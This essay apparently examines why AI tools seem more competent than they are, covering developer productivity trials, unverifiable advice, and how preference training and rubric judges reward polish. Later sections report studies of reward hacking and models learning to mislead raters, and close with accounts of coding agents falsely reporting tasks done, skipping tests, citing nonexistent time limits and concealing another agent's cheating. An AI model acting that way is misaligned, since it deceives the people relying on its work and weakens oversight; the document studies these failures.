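The benchmarks show that faults can survive quick checks, but they don't measure what users believe about the tools. The best-known evidence on those beliefs comes from an earlier METR trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

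The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

The developers had some ability to estimate time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at around 0.6, both with AI and without. They also reported the hours for each task themselves, so their own records contained evidence of the slowdown. But a developer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can't see how long it would have taken without it, and random assignment was needed to provide that comparison. Someone who follows advice likewise can't see what would have happened otherwise.

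Screen recordings showed that developers working with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They were also idle slightly more often. Some said that working with AI took less effort. That could explain why the work felt faster, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether developers were trading speed for ease.

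The slowdown was measured with AI tools from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including ten from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
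|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the original trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both newer estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. The estimates are probably too low, because some developers refused to take part rather than do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people choosier. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data was very weak evidence of how much.

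Users still estimate much larger gains than the measured effects. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the speed-up across the whole second trial at 6%, far less than developers reported. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked about the value of their work instead, respondents gave median estimates of between 1.4 and 2 times. People can save a lot of time on a chart they would never have made by hand, even if the chart isn't worth much. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

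None of this means that the gains are small. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and AI does not help with the other half, a standard economic model gives

researcher's total output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level

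Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree. The estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth. A rough figure from the 2025 trial suggests that AI may take nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, in which case the gain falls to around two.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far it applies to messier work.

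### Faster writing, slower checking

AI tools have so far increased the amount of code written much more than the amount of software released, which would be surprising if code were as easy to check as it is to write. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those who adopted all the generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more changes to their code but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps also rose in most of the app marketplaces they studied, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

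Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied data from inside 718 companies. After firms adopted coding agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code, but finished output rose by too little to distinguish from zero, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent a larger share of changes back for revision.

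Longer reviews could mean that the code was worse, that the changes were more complicated, or that reviewers trusted AI-written code less. In any case, these companies still paid people to read code that had passed the automatic tests, and that reading became the bottleneck.

### Misjudging time and misjudging code

A sceptic could object that the developers in the 2025 trial misjudged their own time, which is a different mistake from misjudging an answer. The trial's details support this objection. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI. The developers seem to have recognised plenty of bad code and misjudged only how long the work took.

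As the objection says, the trial isn't direct evidence that people overrate the code models write. These developers were also about as well placed to judge that code as anyone could be. But they used the tools for many hours, in a field full of tests and records, and were still wrong about whether the tools helped them.

The maintainers' study, by contrast, measured the quality of the code but not what any user thought of it. Someone who took a passing test as proof of a good patch would have been wrong about half the time, but the study did not measure how many people do that. Professional developers often know that a passing test isn't proof, which is why they review code. The owner of the photograph page can't read the code and can judge it by little more than whether the page loads and the login works.

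People could therefore overrate a model's code, most likely in the properties that no test covers. A coding agent could seem better at security than it is for the same reason that a chatbot could seem better at advising on family quarrels than it is. These studies don't show how large the effect is among ordinary users, because none compared users' opinions of the code with an expert's assessment of the same code.

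### What tests still offer

Code still has an advantage over advice, because people can turn many of its slow checks into fast ones. The owner of the photograph page could pay a specialist once to write a test that tries to open the album without a password. The test takes seconds and can run after every change, and its result doesn't depend on whether the owner likes the agent. The owner should still run the test rather than take the agent's word for it, since agents sometimes overstate what they have finished. If a cousin later finds a hole that the test missed, someone can add another test that will catch the same hole within seconds if it comes back.

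The user who wrote to their sister can't do any of this. They can send the letter only once, and a test written after this quarrel would be of little use in the next one.

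## Why does a weak answer look strong to someone who cannot check it?

People judge an adviser largely by the mistakes they notice. Let e be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, and d the detection rate, the share of those errors that the user ever notices. If the user never mistakes a good answer for a bad one, then

share of answers the user sees fail = e × d

The numbers in this table are invented. In this example, the model is worse at advice than at code, and the user catches most errors in code but very few in advice.

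| | Code | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, e | 30% | 50% |
| Detection rate, d | 90% | 5% |
| Failures the user sees, e × d | 27% | 2.5% |
| Errors the user misses, e × (1 − d) | 3% | 47.5% |
| Chance that an answer with no noticed error is right, (1 − e) / (1 − ed) | 96% | 51% |

This user sees the code fail about eleven times as often as the advice. But when the user finds nothing wrong with an answer, it is almost certainly right if it is code and has only about an even chance of being right if it is advice. At these error rates, advice looks better than code whenever the user catches less than 54% of the bad advice, so it would look better even if it were much easier to check than it is here.

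A user who knew the detection rate could divide the 2.5% rate of noticed failures by 5% to get the true error rate of 50%. But nobody can count the errors they missed. A long clean record doesn't help much, because a user has a 60% chance of getting through twenty pieces of advice without noticing a failure. If they began by thinking that this adviser and a perfect one were equally likely, they should then be only about 62% confident of having the perfect one. Twenty programs without a noticed failure would justify more than 99% confidence in having a perfect programmer rather than one who is wrong 30% of the time.

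### What people do when nobody tells them the answer

The illusion therefore depends on people treating "I noticed no errors" as if it meant "there were few errors". Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the model argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

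When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of them adopted the model's fifth answer if its first four had all been right, and 61% did so if the first four had all been wrong. In a second experiment, where students never learned the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%.

The first two experiments took place at different times and used questions the students were unsure of. A third, with 420 students, randomly assigned whether they received feedback. On the last question, the model argued for the wrong answer after the student had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, the previously accurate model persuaded 67% of students and the previously inaccurate one persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

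The same kinds of question came up with and without feedback, so the subject matter can't explain these results. Without feedback, students relied more on the inaccurate model because they didn't learn that it was unreliable. They still rated it as wrong somewhat more often than the accurate one, but at the end they followed both equally readily. Their trust also began high, before they had any evidence that the model was accurate, and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes.

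The experiment is harsher than ordinary use. The model was told to persuade and allowed to lie, and few people use an assistant that is wrong every time. The participants were all students at one university.

When people see a tool make errors, they rely on it less, though perhaps not by as much as they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to win 50 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five, a much bigger drop than in the bids. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted their ability to do that.

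### Quality and polish

Someone who can't find errors in an answer still has to judge it by something. In *LLM verification*, Cunningham (2025) sketches a model in which the reader cares about quality, q, but sees only a signal that mixes it with polish, p:

s = q + p

Among human authors, polish and quality usually go together ("better books have better covers"), partly because writing takes effort. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (Gureckis, 2026) argues that authors included only what mattered when writing was laborious, and that AI has removed the effort of producing text while reading takes as much effort as before. A long, orderly letter of advice used to be a sign that somebody had spent an hour thinking about the problem.

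This example extends Cunningham's model using invented figures, since Cunningham gives no numbers and doesn't apply the model to chatbots in this way. Suppose quality and polish both run from 0 to 10, and human authors tend to score about the same on each. A reader with long experience of human writing learns to estimate quality by halving the signal, which is quality plus polish. Halving is the best simple rule even if the two scores match only loosely, as long as they have the same average and spread. The reader then reads answers from a language model whose polish is always 9.

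| Real quality | Signal from a human | Reader's estimate | Signal from the model | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 9 |

The reader rates the human's answers accurately every time but overrates the model's worst answer by three points. Because they rate the model's best answer accurately, the gap between worst and best shrinks from six points to three, which makes a poor answer harder to tell from a good one.

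Polish doesn't mislead a reader who can check the answer. A user can run the photo-sorting program to see whether it works, however nicely the model has laid out the code, but has no such test for the letter to the sister. Polish therefore does the most to make answers look better than they are where they are hardest to check, and the illusion of competence depends on this.

Cunningham concludes that easily produced polish makes the signal worse and pushes readers to rely more on reputation. The equation taken literally doesn't imply this, because a reader who knows that the model's polish is always 9 can subtract it and recover the quality exactly. The conclusion does follow if polish still varies from one text to the next but no longer tracks quality, as when some authors use AI and others don't, or if readers can see hardly any of the quality to begin with. The user with the letter sees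 warm, well-ordered prose and almost nothing of how the sister will take it, so after discounting the prose, they have very little left to go on. A chatbot's reputation for good advice also comes largely from other users in the same position.

Some evidence suggests that people treat polish as a sign of accuracy. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people asked AI assistants for help with software, and 14 of 16 assumed that one assistant was right simply because its response was well formatted. One participant kept trusting ChatGPT after it had invented a menu option called "Zigzag". The study was small and used early systems, but these users could have checked the answer by opening the menu, and most didn't look critically at it. Training may also encourage polish if it rewards answers for being persuasive.

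### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists worked on much the same problem for decades before chatbots. *The Economics of Credence Goods* recounts how Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when a buyer learns their quality. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes in the shop, and find out about a wine by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after use.

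*Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones needed replacing, and that a patient who has lost a healthy appendix feels no different from one who has lost a diseased one. It also notes that a patient may wrongly blame a dentist when a wisdom tooth that was sound at the last check-up starts to hurt.

The toothache exposes a gap in the e × d formula, which assumes that users never blame good advice. Let f be the share of good answers that the user wrongly counts as failures. Then

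share of answers that seem to fail = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If a user blames good and bad advice at the same rate, the share of advice they think failed will equal that rate, whatever the adviser's true error rate. A user who blames 5% of each will think 5% of the advice failed, whether the adviser is wise or hopeless, and no amount of such experience would tell them which they had.

Economists have mainly studied what sellers do with their advantage. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, ask when experts have a reason to exploit customers who can't judge the service, and what might stop them. This only partly describes chatbots. A dishonest mechanic knows that the brakes were fine, but the company behind a chatbot seldom learns whether a user's letter to their sister worked, so bad advice can persist without anyone intending to cheat.

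Customers at a garage tend to know they are vulnerable, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that they still worry after paying the bill. Chatbot users may be less wary. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, students sided with the model 83% of the time and with a human adviser 65% of the time, though the model may just have argued better.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

The concept of credence goods explains how a poor service can keep its customers, but not why people feel sure the service was good. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and reliable, from wicked ones, where it is absent or biased. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) repeats Hogarth's example of a kind environment, that of a meteorologist who knows a great deal about how weather develops and has plenty of current information to forecast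 from. The meteorologist also finds out the next day whether it rained.

Biased feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. The physician felt each patient's tongue to confirm the hunch, but didn't wash their hands between patients. Many patients then fell ill because the physician had infected them, and every case seemed to confirm the physician's skill.

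Advice about quarrels could work in the same way. Suppose a model tells the user that their sister is cold and resentful. The user writes a guarded letter, the sister sends a guarded reply, and the model seems perceptive. Perhaps more often, things get better anyway and the user credits the advice. The hobby group in the UK trial of personal advice helped to prevent that mistake.

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment and Klein had studied firefighters whose snap decisions were often excellent, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues to what is going on, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback. An experienced fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, while someone picking stocks or predicting politics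 years ahead doesn't, however experienced they are.

Feeling sure of a judgment doesn't make it reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he knew how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as certain afterwards.

The user's sense that a letter "sounds right" is also an intuition, but unlike a programmer's sense that code looks right, it hasn't been tested by thousands of error messages. Most people have only a few serious family quarrels to learn from, and the results come late and could mean several things. Their sense of good advice might still be accurate, especially about someone they know well, but they have had little chance to check it. It is therefore weaker evidence about the model than the programmer's impression.

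### Gell-Mann amnesia

In all of these cases, people trust a bad source because they fail to notice its errors. In a speech about the news media, the novelist Michael Crichton (2002) described readers who notice the errors and still trust the source. They find a newspaper story on a subject they know well hopelessly wrong, then turn the page and read about foreign affairs as if the rest of the paper were more reliable. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia, after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann.

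Several writers have applied the idea to chatbots. In a blog post comparing chatbots to stand-up comedians, Breunig reports that people who rely on AI tools, including lawyers, accountants, salespeople and engineers, keep saying the tools handle nearly everything except work in their own field. In *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia*, Nielsen rewrites Crichton's passage so that the reader finds errors in one answer, opens a new chat and trusts the next answer.

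Breunig's observation has at least three possible explanations, and only some of them involve an illusion. Models may make errors at a similar rate in every field while only experts catch them, which is the e × d effect and involves no forgetting. Lawyers may also ask harder questions about law than about cooking, in which case the model does do worse on law. Or experts may hold answers in their own field to a higher standard, so a lawyer who objects to a loosely worded clause might accept a loosely worded recipe. Amnesia is the additional claim that people who have seen the errors fail to draw the right lesson about other subjects.

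### How far should one error count?

Crichton contrasted the way people read newspapers with the legal maxim that a witness who lies about one thing is unreliable about everything. The maxim seems too strict for a newspaper, because different reporters write the physics story and the foreign story, and the main connection between them is the editors and the paper's standards. A language model is a single system, so an error in one field ought to be stronger evidence about its reliability in others. But its skill is uneven, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier", where a model fails at things people find easy and succeeds at things they find hard.

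How much an error in one field should change a user's trust in another depends on how closely the model's skills in the two fields are related. Suppose a model is equally likely to be careful, with a 10% error rate in every field, or sloppy, with a 40% error rate. Before seeing any answers, a user should expect 25% of its answers about law to be wrong. If it then gets a physics question wrong, the chance that it is sloppy rises to 80%, and its expected error rate in law rises to 34%. If its skill in physics were unrelated to its skill in law, the expected error rate in law would stay at 25%. Real models are presumably somewhere in between.

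The kind of mistake should matter as well. Getting an obscure physical constant wrong suggests only a gap in the model's knowledge of physics. Inventing a source for the constant is more worrying, because a model that does so in physics may well do so in law. Kahneman and Klein think human experts are usually uneven too, and mention auditors who are good with accounts receivable but may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a model's good answers about code are limited evidence of good judgment about families.

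*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) found that people carried distrust of an AI from one subject to another. Participants bet up to ten cents on whether a simulated AI's answers to mathematics or trivia questions were right, and learned the result at once. After a run of confident wrong answers on one type of question, bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. A little over half of the distrust carried over. If anything, participants spread their distrust too widely, since the researchers had added errors to only one type.

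Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails on easy cases seems harder to predict. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evidence about newspapers doesn't suggest that readers simply forget errors either. Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, describes an experiment in which people who saw a correction to a news story trusted the outlet's reporting less, no matter who posted the correction. The forum post *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* questions Crichton's premise that experts find press coverage of their own field full of errors. Its author looked up coverage of their research field and found it reasonably accurate. In one case, the press described a finding about Neanderthal genes and sleep more accurately than the scientist's own headline.

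Users' accounts are mixed. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false claims that models make up and state as fact, 49% said that encountering such claims hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of the people whose trust didn't change may have been cautious from the start, so their response isn't necessarily amnesia. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important questions in areas they knew nothing about, which is the reverse of what Crichton describes.

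Rupert, in a post on AI at work, calls the Gell-Mann effect in AI "pretty well documented" but cites no measurements. Crichton had none either, and had promised his audience "a series of bald assertions". The evidence that someone who catches a chatbot's errors in their own field then trusts it just as much in another is still anecdotal. The betting game is the closest test so far and showed partial transfer, but it told people about every error immediately and labelled the two kinds of question. In ordinary use, weeks may pass between a bad answer about tax and a question about a sister, and the user may not connect them. The e × d effect remains even if people remember perfectly, and the experiments by Jones and colleagues support it much better than any evidence so far supports amnesia.

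### Advice that fits any outcome

Some answers are hard to prove wrong because of how they are worded. Suppose the model says of the sister, "She may need some time before she is ready to talk." If she replies within a day, she needed only a little time; if she replies in June, she needed more; and if she never replies, she isn't ready yet. A more specific answer, such as "She will reply within two weeks if you leave out the money", can turn out to be wrong.

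Vagueness lowers the detection rate even when the forecaster knows no more. If the quarrel could go in ten equally likely ways, someone who has never heard of the family will be wrong nine times in ten if they predict a single outcome, but only one time in ten if their forecast fits nine of them. Crichton made a similar complaint about academic theory, saying that a more knowledgeable critic can refute a close reading of Jane Austen, but that a sweeping theory about the novels is almost impossible to refute.

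A hedge is empty if it would have suited any family and any result, but not all hedging is evasive. A forecast of a 70% chance that the letter will bring a reply expresses real uncertainty, and comparing a few hundred such forecasts with the outcomes would show whether the model is well calibrated. "If she hasn't replied in two weeks, phone her" is also conditional, but it tells the user what to do and when.

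Code leaves much less room for vagueness. The explanation around a program can be as vague as any advice, but the program must put each photograph in some folder, and the user can see where it went. Cunningham suggests asking a model for a way to verify its answer as well as the answer, as programmers do when they ask for tests. For the letter, that might mean asking what sort of reply to expect and by what date. Two weeks of silence would then be weak evidence against the advice, since the sister might have been away.

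## Does training reward looking right over being right?

Warm, well-ordered prose can mislead the raters who help train a language model as easily as it misleads users. When raters miss an error, they may reward the answer that contains it. Training could therefore create part of the gap between how good a model's answers look and how good they are.

### How a rater's choice becomes a model's habit

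Preference training usually relies on a reward model, which learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. In the most common version, the scores are meant to satisfy

score of A − score of B = ln(share of raters who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

so two equally popular answers get equal scores. The language model then writes a great many answers, most of which no person reads, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

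Suppose answer A is right but plain, while answer B contains a serious error but is warmer and better organised. Raters who notice the error always choose A, and raters who miss it choose B 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

| Raters who notice the error | Raters who prefer A | Score of A minus score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | +2.4 |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 |
| 5% | 24% | −1.2 |

The top row might describe a program that crashes, and the bottom row might describe advice about a sister. In the bottom row, most raters prefer B, the wrong answer, so training pushes the model towards it. Even diligent raters can cause this if they miss the error and like the way B is written.

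If A and B were equally well written, the raters who missed the error would split evenly, and the 5% who noticed it would give A a slight lead. Preference training therefore carries some information about real quality even when answers are hard to check, but a difference in style can easily outweigh it. The reward model also learns from many thousands of pairs, so it can pick up recurring features, such as warmth or length, much more easily than the truth about each question. Agreement with the user is another, since participants in Cheng's experiments preferred replies that took their side.

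Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's score rises while the quality it should measure gets worse. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that training against a reward model past a certain point lowered the scores from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for the real goal.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

A reward model is easier to fool than a person, who might immediately see through an answer that fooled the model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training also makes a model's errors harder for people to catch, using two small models that are now long out of date.

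In the first task, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces). Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, another model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

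For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

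| Task and reward | Change in how often people approved the output | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare wrong answers to the same questions.

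After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that tended to pass whatever tests people tried. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so their carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors fooled people far less often.

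The same thing happened with code, which is supposed to be easy to check. The students could run the programs, but with ten minutes and a few tests, they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

Later work has cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had scored arguments about a story without seeing the story. The language model saw only the opening, which in roughly 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, only to make its answers sound correct.

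Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern for the general reward model, though without human judges. They then showed both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study.

Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either. That is a fair reason to withhold the story from the reward model, since a rater with three minutes can't read it properly, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from the model that has to answer.

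The reading figures are therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary preference training leads models to mislead people. The programming result has problems too, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that part. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only this experiment's evidence for how large that incentive is.

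Their repaired version fits the two-answer example quite well. Once the judge had the information it needed, training for its approval made the model more accurate. But in another run, with the newer model and the new prompts but most of the story hidden again, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall. This suggests that a badly informed judge may not be enough by itself to make a model worse.

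### Rubrics and AI judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, and developers now often replace them with a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, and a language model that judges whether an answer meets each one. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this has become a standard way to train models on tasks without verifiable answers. The judge's decisions add up to a score between 0 and 1:

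reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) ÷ total weight

A rubric for the question about the sister might give 3 points for suggesting a concrete next step, 2 for acknowledging her side and 1 for not claiming to know her motives. A reply that did the first two but called her resentful would score 5/6, or about 0.83. A rubric is more specific than asking a rater which of two replies they prefer, and developers can see why an answer scored well. But no criterion can measure whether the sister will change her mind, because whoever writes the rubric doesn't know.

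Such a reward can fail because the judge applies the rubric badly or the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a much stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models from different companies then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but the panel's marks were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit but all three panel models rejected.

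| Judge used in training | Medicine: new credits the whole panel rejected | Science: new credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judges made the same kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, implied something it should have stated, or was only on the right general topic.

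Because the questions were the same in both cases, this comparison isolates the effect of the judge's ability to check answers. With the weak judge, the gap between apparent and real quality widened as training went on, as one would expect if training for approval causes an illusion of competence. The gap stayed much smaller with the strong judge. The measure of real quality is the opinion of three AI models, which may share blind spots, although they agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

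Better judges didn't solve the problem of incomplete rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

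One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including things such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. The trained model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would prevent the increase in false claims.

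In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately planted weaknesses in a judge, because nobody knows exactly what a judge's weaknesses are in ordinary training. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to earn the bonus while its score from the unmodified judge stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the original model scored 42.8. Training with the unmodified judge raised this to 47.4, but training with the judge that rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The model did not learn to exploit the bonus in the other two experiments. It rarely produced the features they rewarded, and Wang and colleagues suspect it needed longer to discover them.

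The model found a planted preference sooner when good answers already tended to have the favoured feature, though there were only six cases. If the pattern holds, and polish goes with quality in a model's early answers as it does in human writing, polish should be one of the first things the model learns to exaggerate.

Language models often write the rubrics as well, which adds another source of error. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied documents could not answer. One question asked for a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gave full marks on that point for "0.0%", apparently treating a lack of evidence as evidence that the drug never works. An answer of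 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the documents gave no such figure scored 36.

On 150 questions of this sort, an answer written to exploit the rubric matched or beat the honest one 8% to 26% of the time, depending on which model wrote the rubric. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers decide that an answer is dishonest. They used a model to decide this, and on a harder subset, different settings for that model gave rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same rubrics and answers. Qin and colleagues had a strong model write the deceptive answers on purpose, so the figures show that training could exploit these rubrics, but not how often it does.

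Partial remedies exist. *Rubric Dropout* describes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the training target keeps changing. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts, but neither method helps much if nobody can tell what a good answer would be.

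It is also uncertain how far these results apply to the models people use. The experiments used small open models, and the leading companies reveal few details of their own training methods. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, for example, Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Claude Opus 5.

### Work that looks finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, describes what looks like the same problem in commercial models. He thinks models are improving faster at seeming useful than at being useful, especially on work that is hard to check. A project appears to go well, and the user discovers only later how little the model achieved.

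This evidence is mostly one expert's experience with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, along with impressions from other users. Greenblatt often ran agents unsupervised for long periods on very difficult tasks, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of the problem.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran several jobs at once, make those jobs interruptible, and test the result. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt jobs and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the change, it said it had not.

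Other agents left out bad news. One ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail with error messages and reported that the task was done. Another built a set of test questions that gave away an intermediate step of their solutions. It showed a tidy sample without mentioning the problem, then described it as soon as Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues. Greenblatt tried making the agents complete an exit checklist, but they sometimes said they had completed it when they hadn't, or cited time limits that didn't exist.

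In Greenblatt's experience, having a second model review the first one's work helps in simple cases, but the first model's write-up sometimes convinces the reviewer that the work succeeded when it didn't. Occasionally this happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly the kind of cheating involved. In one project, several agents worked separately on raising a score, and one of them cheated blatantly. The agent that merged their work knew about the cheating but did not clearly say so until it was asked, after Greenblatt had already wasted time on the merged version.

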